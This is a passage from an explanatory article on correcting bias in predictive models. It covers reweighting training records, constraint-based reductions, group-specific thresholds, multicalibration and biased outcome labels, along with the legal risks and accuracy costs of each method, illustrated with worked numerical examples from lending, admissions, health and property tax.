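At every level of injected bias, the model trained on the rubric showed almost no bias in the gender-swapping test. It also admitted the most gender-balanced class and the one with the highest true scores. The main alternatives did worse for different reasons:

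- Removing signs of gender from the text left enough clues for the model to reproduce part of the bias.
- Making the embeddings uncorrelated with gender pushed the model towards admitting men and women at equal rates, which held back women because their applications were stronger on average.
- Averaging each applicant's predicted scores as a man and as a woman removed the small advantage for women in the original model. That advantage seems to have made up for strengths that the embeddings missed, so the class had fewer women and weaker academic records.

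A model that used both the rubric and the embeddings predicted the biased scores better than a model that used only the rubric, but it predicted the true scores worse, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' rule would suggest.

This test favored the method because the scores that counted as true came from the same scoring guide the researchers used to write the rubric, so the rubric was bound to contain most of what mattered. An employer whose managers can't explain what they look for would probably benefit less. The rubric also can't remove a bias tied to one of its own criteria. When the researchers added a bonus for degrees in economics, business and engineering, which mostly went to men, the quality of the admitted class fell as the bonus grew.

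The first term in the formula also points to another possible explanation for why Amazon's hiring tool penalized the word "women's". If the tool's data left out qualities that matter for the job and are correlated with gender, a model could have used the word as a proxy for them. Isley and colleagues point out that this could produce a penalty even without prejudice in the hiring records.

### Reweighting the training records

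If past decisions favoured one group, a developer can give some records more influence than others. Kamiran and Calders want the weighted records to show no connection between group and outcome. The formula, as the software company Holistic AI gives it in its documentation, divides the expected share of each combination by the observed share:

weight = (share of records in the group × share of records with the outcome) / share of records with both.

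Kamiran and Calders illustrate their measure of discrimination with ten job applicants. Employers accepted four of the five men and two of the five women. If sex had made no difference, they would have accepted three of each. The weight for an accepted man is the expected share of accepted men among all applicants divided by the actual share, or (0.5 × 0.6)/0.4 = 0.75. The other weights follow in the same way.

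| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 4 × 0.75 = 3 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Women | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 3 × 0.67 = 2 |

In the weighted data, both groups have an acceptance rate of 60%. The developer then trains an ordinary model on the weighted records. Some programs can't use weights, so Kamiran and Calders also describe a version that duplicates some records and drops others. Another of their methods, massaging, changes the recorded outcomes of borderline applicants.

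Equal rates in the training data don't guarantee equal rates in the predictions. Suppose the employers accepted everyone who had played football at school and nobody else. Every footballer in the records was accepted, so their acceptance rate is still 100% after any reweighting. A flexible model will still accept footballers and reject everyone else.

The method also assumes that the whole gap is unjustified. If the men in the example really were better qualified, the weights would remove a difference that the employer had reason to keep.

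### Turning a constraint into weights

A developer who wants more control can state the condition that the finished model has to meet. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, found a way to do this with ordinary training software. Their approach works for several conditions, including equal selection rates (called demographic parity) and equal false positive and false negative rates (called equalized odds). For equal approval rates on loans, it works roughly as follows:

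1. The program trains an ordinary model and compares each group's approval rate with the overall rate.
2. It adds a small charge for every approval in the group with the higher rate and a reward for every approval in the other group.
3. It turns these charges into weights on the training records and trains a new model.
4. It repeats the process, raising the charges while the gap persists and lowering them if the gap reverses.
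5. It stops when further changes would bring little improvement, and keeps all the models. For each applicant, the lender picks one of them at random and follows its decision.

The third step is easiest to see with numbers. Group A makes up 80% of the records and group B 20%, and the model approves group A too often. An ordinary mistake costs 1. The program charges 0.1 for each approval in group A and gives a reward of 0.4 for each approval in group B. (The two must balance, and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2 × 0.4.)

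| Record | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Weight | Correct answer in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | Approve |
| Group A, defaulted | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | Refuse |
| Group B, repaid | −0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | Approve |
| Group B, defaulted | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | Refuse |

The weight is the difference between the two costs. A borrower in group B who repaid now counts more than twice as much as one who defaulted, so the next model will approve more people in that group. If the reward rose above 1, the program would treat approval as correct even for group B's defaulters. For equalized odds, the charges also depend on whether the person repaid.

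The random choice in the last step lets the lender balance the models to come close to meeting the condition, but two identical applicants can then get different answers. With only two groups, a developer can avoid this by trying a range of charges and choosing the single best model.

Agarwal and colleagues tested their approach on data about income, reoffending, bar exam results and occupations. Allowing for chance, it did as well as or better than the alternatives on every dataset. Reweighting often left a substantial gap. Unlike group-specific thresholds, their approach doesn't require data on an applicant's group at the time of the decision. But all the models in these tests were given that data, so the results are weaker evidence of how the approach performs without it.

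The mathematical guarantee is also weaker for small groups. A model that meets the condition on the training records may not meet it for new people, and it is likely to fall further short when the group is smaller.

### Setting thresholds after training

Hardt and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged and adjust only how the organisation acts on the model's scores. Their method needs each person's score, group and outcome from past cases.

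The student example from the first section shows how it works. The model flagged 60% of the students in group A who left and 10% of those who stayed. In group B, it flagged 90% and 40%. To equalize both rates, the university can flag a random share *a* of the unflagged students in group A and keep only a random share *b* of the flags in group B. The two rates match when

0.10 + 0.90a = 0.40b and 0.60 + 0.40a = 0.90b.

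The solution is a = 3/13 and b = 10/13.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students with a score of 0.6 | Flag all | Flag 77% |
| Students with a score of 0.1 | Flag 23% | Flag none |
| Flagged among those who leave | 69% | 69% |
| Flagged among those who stay | 31% | 31% |

The error rates are now equal, but the flags are right for only 69% of students, down from 78%. The university has better options if the score has more than two values, because it can then choose a threshold for each group. It will often still need to set two thresholds within a group and choose at random which students between them to flag.

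*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) objects that such rules treat similar people differently. In the example, a student with a score of 0.1 has a 23% chance of being flagged in group A and no chance in group B.

Hardt and colleagues also propose a weaker condition, "equal opportunity", which applies only to people with the good outcome. For loans, this means people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group. One fixed threshold per group can achieve it without random choices.

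They compared the rules using the credit scores of 301,536 Americans from 2003. Their imaginary lender makes money only on people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account. The table shows its profit as a share of the maximum.

| Rule | Profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal approval among people who would not default | 92.8% |
| Equal approval among those who would not default and among those who would | 80.2% |
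| Equal approval rates overall | 69.8% |

Equalized odds is expensive here because the lender has to predict as badly for every group as it does for the group it predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because it shifts the cost of poor predictions from the borrowers the lender misjudges to the lender, which can pay for better data. They recommend adjusting thresholds only after the organisation has done what it can to improve its data and inputs.

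They also prove that it's impossible to tell from scores, groups and outcomes alone why a gap exists. A lender's score might use an input that reveals race, or it might use only wealth, which affects repayment directly. The statistics can be identical in both cases, and the method would then make the same adjustment, although many people would judge the two scores differently.

### Calibrating for many groups at once

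The philosopher Lily Hu's objection to calibration was that everybody belongs to many groups. A score can be calibrated for men, women, younger people and older people, yet be wrong for every combination of sex and age. Suppose a model gives everyone a score of 50%, there are 100 people in each combination, and these are the shares for whom the outcome occurs:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
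| Men | 40% | 60% |
| Women | 60% | 40% |

Each row and column averages 50%, so a check by sex and another by age would find nothing wrong.

Multicalibration, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced, requires a score to be approximately calibrated for every group in a large collection, including groups that overlap. A simple procedure is as follows:

1. The developer lists the groups, for example every combination of sex, age band and region, and chooses a tolerance such as five percentage points.
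2. Within each group, the program compares the average score with the average outcome for people who have similar scores.
3. If the difference exceeds the tolerance, the program adds it to the scores of those people.
4. It checks all the groups again, because the change may have upset another group that shares some of the same members. It stops when no difference is too large.

The process has to end because every correction lowers the mean squared error on the training data, which can't fall below zero. Moving the scores of a share *w* of the population by *d*, so that their average matches the group's average outcome, lowers the error by w × d². In the table above, each correction moves the scores of a quarter of the people by 0.1 and lowers the error by 0.0025.

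*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* proves that such a score exists for any collection of large groups and is only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. Very small groups are a problem because their average outcomes are too uncertain.

Multicalibration can also prevent some tricks that ordinary calibration allows. An official who gave every white defendant the average score would fail the check if the groups checked included white defendants with long criminal records. But the method doesn't equalize error rates, which will still differ if the base rates do.

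### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

Thresholds, multicalibration and constraints on error rates all rely on the recorded outcomes being correct. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are qualified for a job, but prejudiced managers recorded all of the men and only 50 of the women as qualified. A model then selects 80 of the men and 40 of the women recorded as qualified. It satisfies equal opportunity, because it has selected 80% of the people recorded as qualified in each group. But it has selected only 40% of the women who are actually qualified, compared with 80% of the men.

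Reweighting the data or requiring equal selection rates could help in this case because neither relies on the recorded difference between the groups. Both would be wrong if the difference were real, so the choice depends on judging whether it is, which can't be done with a formula. Hardt and colleagues warn that the target itself may be unreliable or biased and that people who know the field have to examine it.

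### Could the correction be unlawful?

Thresholds that depend on race or sex face the greatest legal risk in the United States, because they openly treat people differently. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex in any part of a credit transaction, so a lender that copied Hardt and colleagues' credit example would take a serious legal risk. The Civil Rights Act of 1991, which set out the steps of a disparate-impact claim, also bans employers from using different cutoffs on employment tests because of race or sex.

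Methods that use the group only during training are harder to classify. Isley and colleagues think that admissions models probably can't use gender or other demographic inputs after the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against Harvard's race-conscious admissions. They add that making embeddings uncorrelated with a group might count as illegal "balancing", though they cite appeals court decisions that may support the opposite conclusion. Their rubric doesn't use gender, which makes it safer against a claim of disparate treatment. But excluding group membership also prevents a university or hospital from considering it where that would be justified, as with some medical risks.

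### Do the methods hold up in practice?

Developers can easily try these corrections, since the free toolkit AIF360 includes reweighting and the package fairlearn includes the reductions approach. The availability of these tools doesn't show how many organisations use them for real decisions.

A recent test on medical records suggests that the standard tools should be used with care. In *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026) predicted which of 67,901 high-risk patients would develop kidney failure within a year. About 4% did. The ordinary model identified 38% of those who did, but a smaller share among Black, Hispanic and Asian patients than among white patients. The researchers added a penalty for each group's gap and searched for the best combination of penalties. They also ran the reductions approach from fairlearn,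 mostly with its default settings. The table shows some of the results, with gaps in percentage points relative to white patients.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of kidney failures found | Gap for Black patients | Gap for Asian patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 38% | 6 | 15 |
| With penalties | 95% | 39% | 0 | 10 |
| Reductions, looser constraint | 96% | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| Reductions, tighter constraint | 95% | 4% | 4 | 1 |
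| Reductions, range of charges | 40% | 83% | 0 | 17 |

The penalties cut the average gap by 85% with almost no change in accuracy. The looser constraint removed the measured gaps and had the highest accuracy, but it missed 86% of the patients who needed help. Someone who looked only at accuracy and fairness would have chosen that constraint. Better settings might have improved these results, so they show the risk of using the package without tuning but don't prove that the approach can't work.

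Asian patients were still worse off under the penalties that worked best overall. The data included only 1,434 Asian patients, about 100 of whom developed kidney failure. Other penalties reduced their gap to between 2 and 4 points, but the share of all kidney failures that the model found was then 6 to 11 points lower.

A correction that works on one set of records may also fail on another. The university's random flags equalized the error rates because the original model caught 90% of the students in group B who left. If the model caught only 75% of them at a second university, with everything else the same, the adjusted rule would catch 58% of leavers in group B and 69% in group A. The second university would have to measure its own rates and calculate new shares. Nakamoto and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether their gains carry over to other patients.

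The experiments with credit scores, applications and kidney patients all used stored records. None of them tested a corrected model in practice, where doctors or admissions officers might ignore its advice and applicants might change their behaviour.

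## How much accuracy does correction cost?

The corrections described so far reduced accuracy or profit by very different amounts. Zink and Rose's constraint on insurance payments lowered R-squared by half a percentage point, but a rule of equal approval rates cost Hardt and colleagues' imaginary lender about 30% of its profit. The loss depends partly on how good the original model was.

### The fairness-accuracy frontier

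Suppose a university can choose between four models that predict which students will leave. Each model's gap is the difference between its false negative rates for two groups of students.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20 points |
| 2 | 79% | 8 points |
| 3 | 74% | 0 points |
| 4 | 75% | 15 points |

Model 2 is more accurate than model 4 and has a smaller gap, so a university that uses model 4 can improve on both by switching to model 2. Models 1, 2 and 3 form the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of models for which neither accuracy nor fairness can improve without the other getting worse. A university that uses model 1 therefore has to accept lower accuracy to reduce the gap. Switching to model 2 reduces the gap by 12 points and lowers accuracy by one point. Removing the last 8 points of the gap lowers accuracy by another five.

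A test of only one correction method can greatly overestimate the accuracy lost by making a model fairer. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) tests several methods on the COMPAS data. An ordinary model was 68.1% accurate and had a gap in error rates of 24.2 percentage points. One correction lowered accuracy to 59.5% and still left a gap of 20.5 points. The paper's own method reduced the gap to 13.0 points and was 67.8% accurate, a loss smaller than the reported uncertainty.

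A model can also be on the frontier by being equally inaccurate for every group. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) defines the frontier using each group's error rate as well as the gap between groups. Suppose one model has error rates of 10% and 20% for two groups, and another has 22% for both. The second model is on the frontier if no other model has equal error rates below 22%, even though the first is more accurate for both groups.

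### When a better model is also fairer

Many American property tax assessments are well inside the frontier. Local assessors estimate what each home would sell for, and the owner pays tax in proportion to the estimate. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) compared assessments with prices in 26 million sales between 2018 and 2023. In 98% of counties, assessors valued cheaper homes at a higher percentage of their sale price than expensive ones.

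The main cause of the bias is a lack of information. Suppose an assessor knows too little to tell apart two homes worth $100,000 and $300,000, and values both at the average, $200,000. At a tax rate of 1%, each owner pays $2,000, which is 2% of the cheaper home's value and 0.67% of the other's. If better data moves the estimates to $140,000 and $260,000, each error falls from $100,000 to $40,000, and the owners pay 1.4% and 0.87% of their homes' values.

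Smith and colleagues built two simple models for each of 2,059 counties, one using three features of each property and one using every feature on file. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. They then tried a more realistic reform, adding census data about neighbourhoods (but not race) to the assessors' existing valuations. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of those.

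These figures leave out the many counties where the extra data made no clear difference. They also reflect how basic current methods are. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used regression-based valuation models. An office whose model was already close to the best achievable might have to give up some accuracy to reduce bias.

Greater accuracy can also make a property tax less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct overestimates, but if they mostly help owners of expensive homes, a larger share of the tax falls on everyone else.

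### Accuracy against biased records

A correction can lower a model's measured accuracy without making its predictions worse. If the recorded outcomes are biased against a group, a model that treats the group correctly will disagree with the records more often.

Suppose 800 job applicants belong to group A and 200 to group B. Half of each group pass a test. Of those who pass, 80% are qualified, compared with 20% of those who fail. Managers recorded group A's qualifications correctly, but recorded a random half of group B's qualified applicants as unqualified.

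| Group B | Recorded as qualified | Recorded as unqualified | Actually qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Failed the test | 10 | 90 | 20 |

The model that best matches the records accepts everyone in group A who passed and rejects all of group B, because the records show most of group B's passers as unqualified. If the model must satisfy equal opportunity, the best model accepts everyone who passed, and so accepts 80% of the people recorded as qualified in each group (320 of 400 in group A and 40 of 50 in group B).

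| Model | Accuracy against the records | Accuracy against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Without the constraint | 79% | 74% |
| With equal opportunity | 77% | 80% |

The constraint seems to cost two points of accuracy but really adds six.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that equal opportunity can recover the truly best model under the following assumptions:

- The best possible rule selects the same share of each group and has the same error rate in each, with its errors spread at random. The groups therefore have equal base rates.
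- The records for group A are correct. In group B, some people are missing and some qualified people have the wrong label, but this does not depend on their other characteristics.
- The model can use or infer each person's group, and there is unlimited data.

Let r be group B's share of the population and η the error rate of the best rule. Let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of qualified and unqualified members of group B who remain in the records, and ν the share of the remaining qualified members with the wrong label. One condition is

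(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0.

In the example, the left-hand side is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.2) = 0.44. The first term is group A's contribution. A model that rejected everyone in group B would also have to reject everyone in group A, which would cause many errors. A second, similar condition stops the model from accepting everyone. Both conditions hold for any amount of this kind of bias if group B is at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time.

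In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) showed that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and extended the result to cases where the best rule's error rate varies from person to person.

Other constraints can fail on the same records. In the example, accepting everyone who passed gives a false positive rate of 20% in group A but an apparent 40% in group B, because the mislabelled people count as errors. Equalized odds would therefore rule out the best model.

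The assumption that the mislabelling is random matters. The hiring model in the previous section satisfied equal opportunity when measured against the recorded labels, but missed most of the qualified women. This could happen if managers had marked down women with career breaks, since a model can learn to mark them down too. The constraint can also reduce true accuracy if the groups' base rates really differ. An organisation rarely knows enough about its records to be sure that a measured loss of accuracy isn't real.

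*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) argues that some trade-offs found in tests on fixed records may disappear after deployment because the population changes. For example, users of the speech recognition service described earlier may leave if it serves them badly.

### Equally accurate models with different gaps

Overall accuracy depends on how many mistakes a model makes, whoever they affect. Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 people in each group have an even chance of repaying. Approving or refusing these 100 people does not change the expected number of mistakes. A model that approves the 50 in group A and refuses the 50 in group B therefore has the same expected accuracy as one that does the opposite, but switching between them changes the difference between the groups' approval rates by 20 percentage points.

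The model a developer gets can depend on chance, such as the order in which the program reads the records. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) provides methods for sampling equally accurate models and finding the fairest. It also derives the probability that the prediction for a person will change from one such model to another.

Coston and colleagues looked for alternatives to COMPAS that used only defendants' ages and numbers of prior offences. They considered models whose prediction error was at most about 1% higher than COMPAS's. The table shows how much higher Black defendants' average scores were than white defendants', on a scale from 0 to 100.

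| Defendants | Smallest gap | Largest gap | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −6.0 | 12.0 | 19.4 |
| Those who reoffended | 4.9 | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| Those who did not | 4.4 | 11.7 | 17.4 |

COMPAS had a larger gap than any alternative on all three measures. The comparison may favour the alternatives somewhat, because they were trained on data from defendants in the same county. None of them eliminated the gap among people with the same outcome, so eliminating it would probably require giving up some accuracy.

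### When has a firm searched enough?

In an American disparate-impact case, an equally effective model with a smaller gap between groups, known as a less discriminatory algorithm, can be evidence against the firm. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that results on existing records can't establish that a model qualifies. Someone with those records could write a rule that accepts only the past applicants who succeeded, plus everyone who applied later. The rule would have perfect accuracy on the old records and no gap on the new ones, but it would be useless for choosing among new applicants.

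Testing on held-out data would normally expose such a rule, but there may be no unseen data left by the time a case reaches court. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask whether an alternative is reasonable, for example by comparing its complexity with the original's. They prove that models with smaller gaps exist in most reasonable settings. Finding the best one is NP-hard, which means no known method finds it efficiently in every case, but they argue that a useful search is probably still possible.

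A firm could still keep searching forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a stopping rule, which they first released in December 2025:

1. The firm divides the cost of training one more model by the value of reducing the gap by one point. The result is the smallest expected gain worth paying for.
2. It trains a model using a fixed procedure with some randomness in it, and discards any model that doesn't meet its business needs.
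3. It measures the model's gap in selection rates and keeps the model with the smallest gap so far.
4. It calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next model will be better. If the firm accepts a 5% risk of error, the limit after t models is 1 − (20(t − 1) + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)).
5. It multiplies this limit by the smallest gap so far, since no model can reduce the gap by more than that. It stops when the product is below the gain from the first step.

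Suppose the best model so far has a gap of 8 percentage points.

| Models trained | Limit on the chance of a better model | Limit on the expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 7.4% | 0.59 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.08 points |

If a model costs $500 to train and the firm values a one-point reduction in the gap at $1,000, training another model is worthwhile only if it is expected to reduce the gap by at least half a point. If the best gap stayed at 8 points, the firm would stop after about 120 models.

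A firm that follows the rule will, with at least 95% probability, stop only when one more model isn't worth its cost. This guarantee holds even if the firm checks after every model. But the model with the smallest measured gap usually looks better than it is, because luck helped make that measurement small. The proof assumes that this overestimate doesn't shrink as the search continues.

Hays and colleagues tested the rule on public data about income, employment and mortgages, using three common types of model. The gap often varied by about 20 percentage points between models trained in the same way, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. After about 60 models, the true expected gain from training another was hundredths of a percentage point. The rule generally required tens more models than necessary because it makes few assumptions. The loss of accuracy was larger for random forests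 on the mortgage data, where choosing the model with the smallest gap could lower accuracy by about five points.

The researchers estimate that the search, with about 4 million models to train, would cost only $165 on rented computers. But each model learned from at most 3,000 records, whereas a lender may have millions. Larger datasets make training more expensive and would probably make the models more alike, leaving less to gain from retraining.

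The rule also covers only one way of searching. A hospital could retrain a model of medical costs until it reached the rule's stopping point and still miss the larger improvement from predicting illness instead.

### Estimating the frontier from incomplete data

A developer can only estimate where the frontier is. Fallah and colleagues studied linear models used for two groups and found that estimation errors can harm one group and help the other. In the earlier example with outcomes of 10 and 20, a developer who gives both groups equal weight should predict 15. If sampling error moves the prediction to 15.5, the average squared error of the two groups rises only from 25 to 25.25, but the first group's error rises to 30.25 while the second's falls to 20.25.

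The gap between the estimated and intended errors shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many records. If a lender already knows how applicants' characteristics are distributed, it should collect more repayment records from groups that have more weight in its goal and more varied characteristics. If it doesn't, and different characteristics predict default in each group, it should collect similar numbers of records from each group.

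Lenders also don't know whether the people they rejected would have repaid. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that a lender can sometimes still be sure its model could be improved. Suppose a bank approved 900 of 1,000 applicants of a certain type in each of two equally large groups, and 600 of those approved defaulted. Even if the other 100 would all have repaid, at least 60% of these applicants would default. Refusing all of them would reduce the bank's mistakes in both groups without changing the gap in approval rates. More generally, if the records show that the current model is off the frontier whatever the missing outcomes were, Liu and colleagues can construct a single alternative that is better in every case.

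Liu and colleagues can estimate the whole frontier, and test whether a less discriminatory algorithm exists, if people with the same recorded characteristics have the same chance of repaying whether or not the bank approved them. This assumption would be false if loan officers used information that isn't in the records, as the police officers did in the search example. They have not yet published applications to real data.

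Coston and colleagues made the same assumption when they tested credit models using 7,414 loan applications to an Australian bank, which had funded 44.9% of them. They simulated the outcomes so they would know what happened to rejected applicants. Testing the models only on funded applicants understated the gap in predicted risk between people from disadvantaged areas and everyone else. They reduced the gap with little loss of accuracy by estimating outcomes for rejected applicants during training.

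### Why some corrections cost almost nothing

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four settings where there was not enough help for everyone who needed it. They used data on mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail in Kansas, housing inspections in San Jose, support for students in El Salvador and a crowdfunding site for American teachers. In each case, they set separate thresholds so that the programme would reach the same share of those in need in every group.

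Before correction, the models in Kansas reached white people in need at a rate 50% higher than non-white people in need, and one disparity in El Salvador was as high as 250%. When the researchers tested the corrected models on later data, the correction greatly reduced the disparities. The share of places that went to people who needed them never changed by more than one percentage point.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that the programmes had few places. In El Salvador, for example, there were 10,000 places for about 300,000 students, so the people just above and just below the cutoff were all likely to need help. If a programme with 500 places gives 50 of them to people from another group, replacing people who have a 60% chance of needing help with people who have a 58% chance, the expected number of places that go to people who need help falls by one. If the replacements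 have only a 30% chance, it falls by 15.

The other possible reason is that the models predicted need about equally well in each group. The tax audits described earlier were different, because errors on high-income returns seemed harder to predict. Catching the same share of misreporters at every income level meant giving up most of the tax the audits would otherwise have found.

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) found larger losses of accuracy when applying group-specific thresholds to several kinds of data. Accuracy fell by at most 3.5 percentage points on data about reoffending and income, but by 7 to 13 points on health data. On another dataset, it fell by about 15 points for two models but only one point for a third.

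The fairness constraint may not account for all of this loss. Narla's software chose thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on people with the outcome and its accuracy on people without it. If 10% of people have the outcome, a model that flags nobody is 90% accurate but has a balanced accuracy of 50%. Switching to balanced accuracy can therefore lower ordinary accuracy even without a fairness constraint.

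The correction reduced the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where it was originally above 20 percentage points. The five failures disappeared when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the thresholds using held-out data. But the correction widened the gap in three of the four cases where it was originally below 5 points, so a developer who finds only a small gap may do better to leave the model alone.
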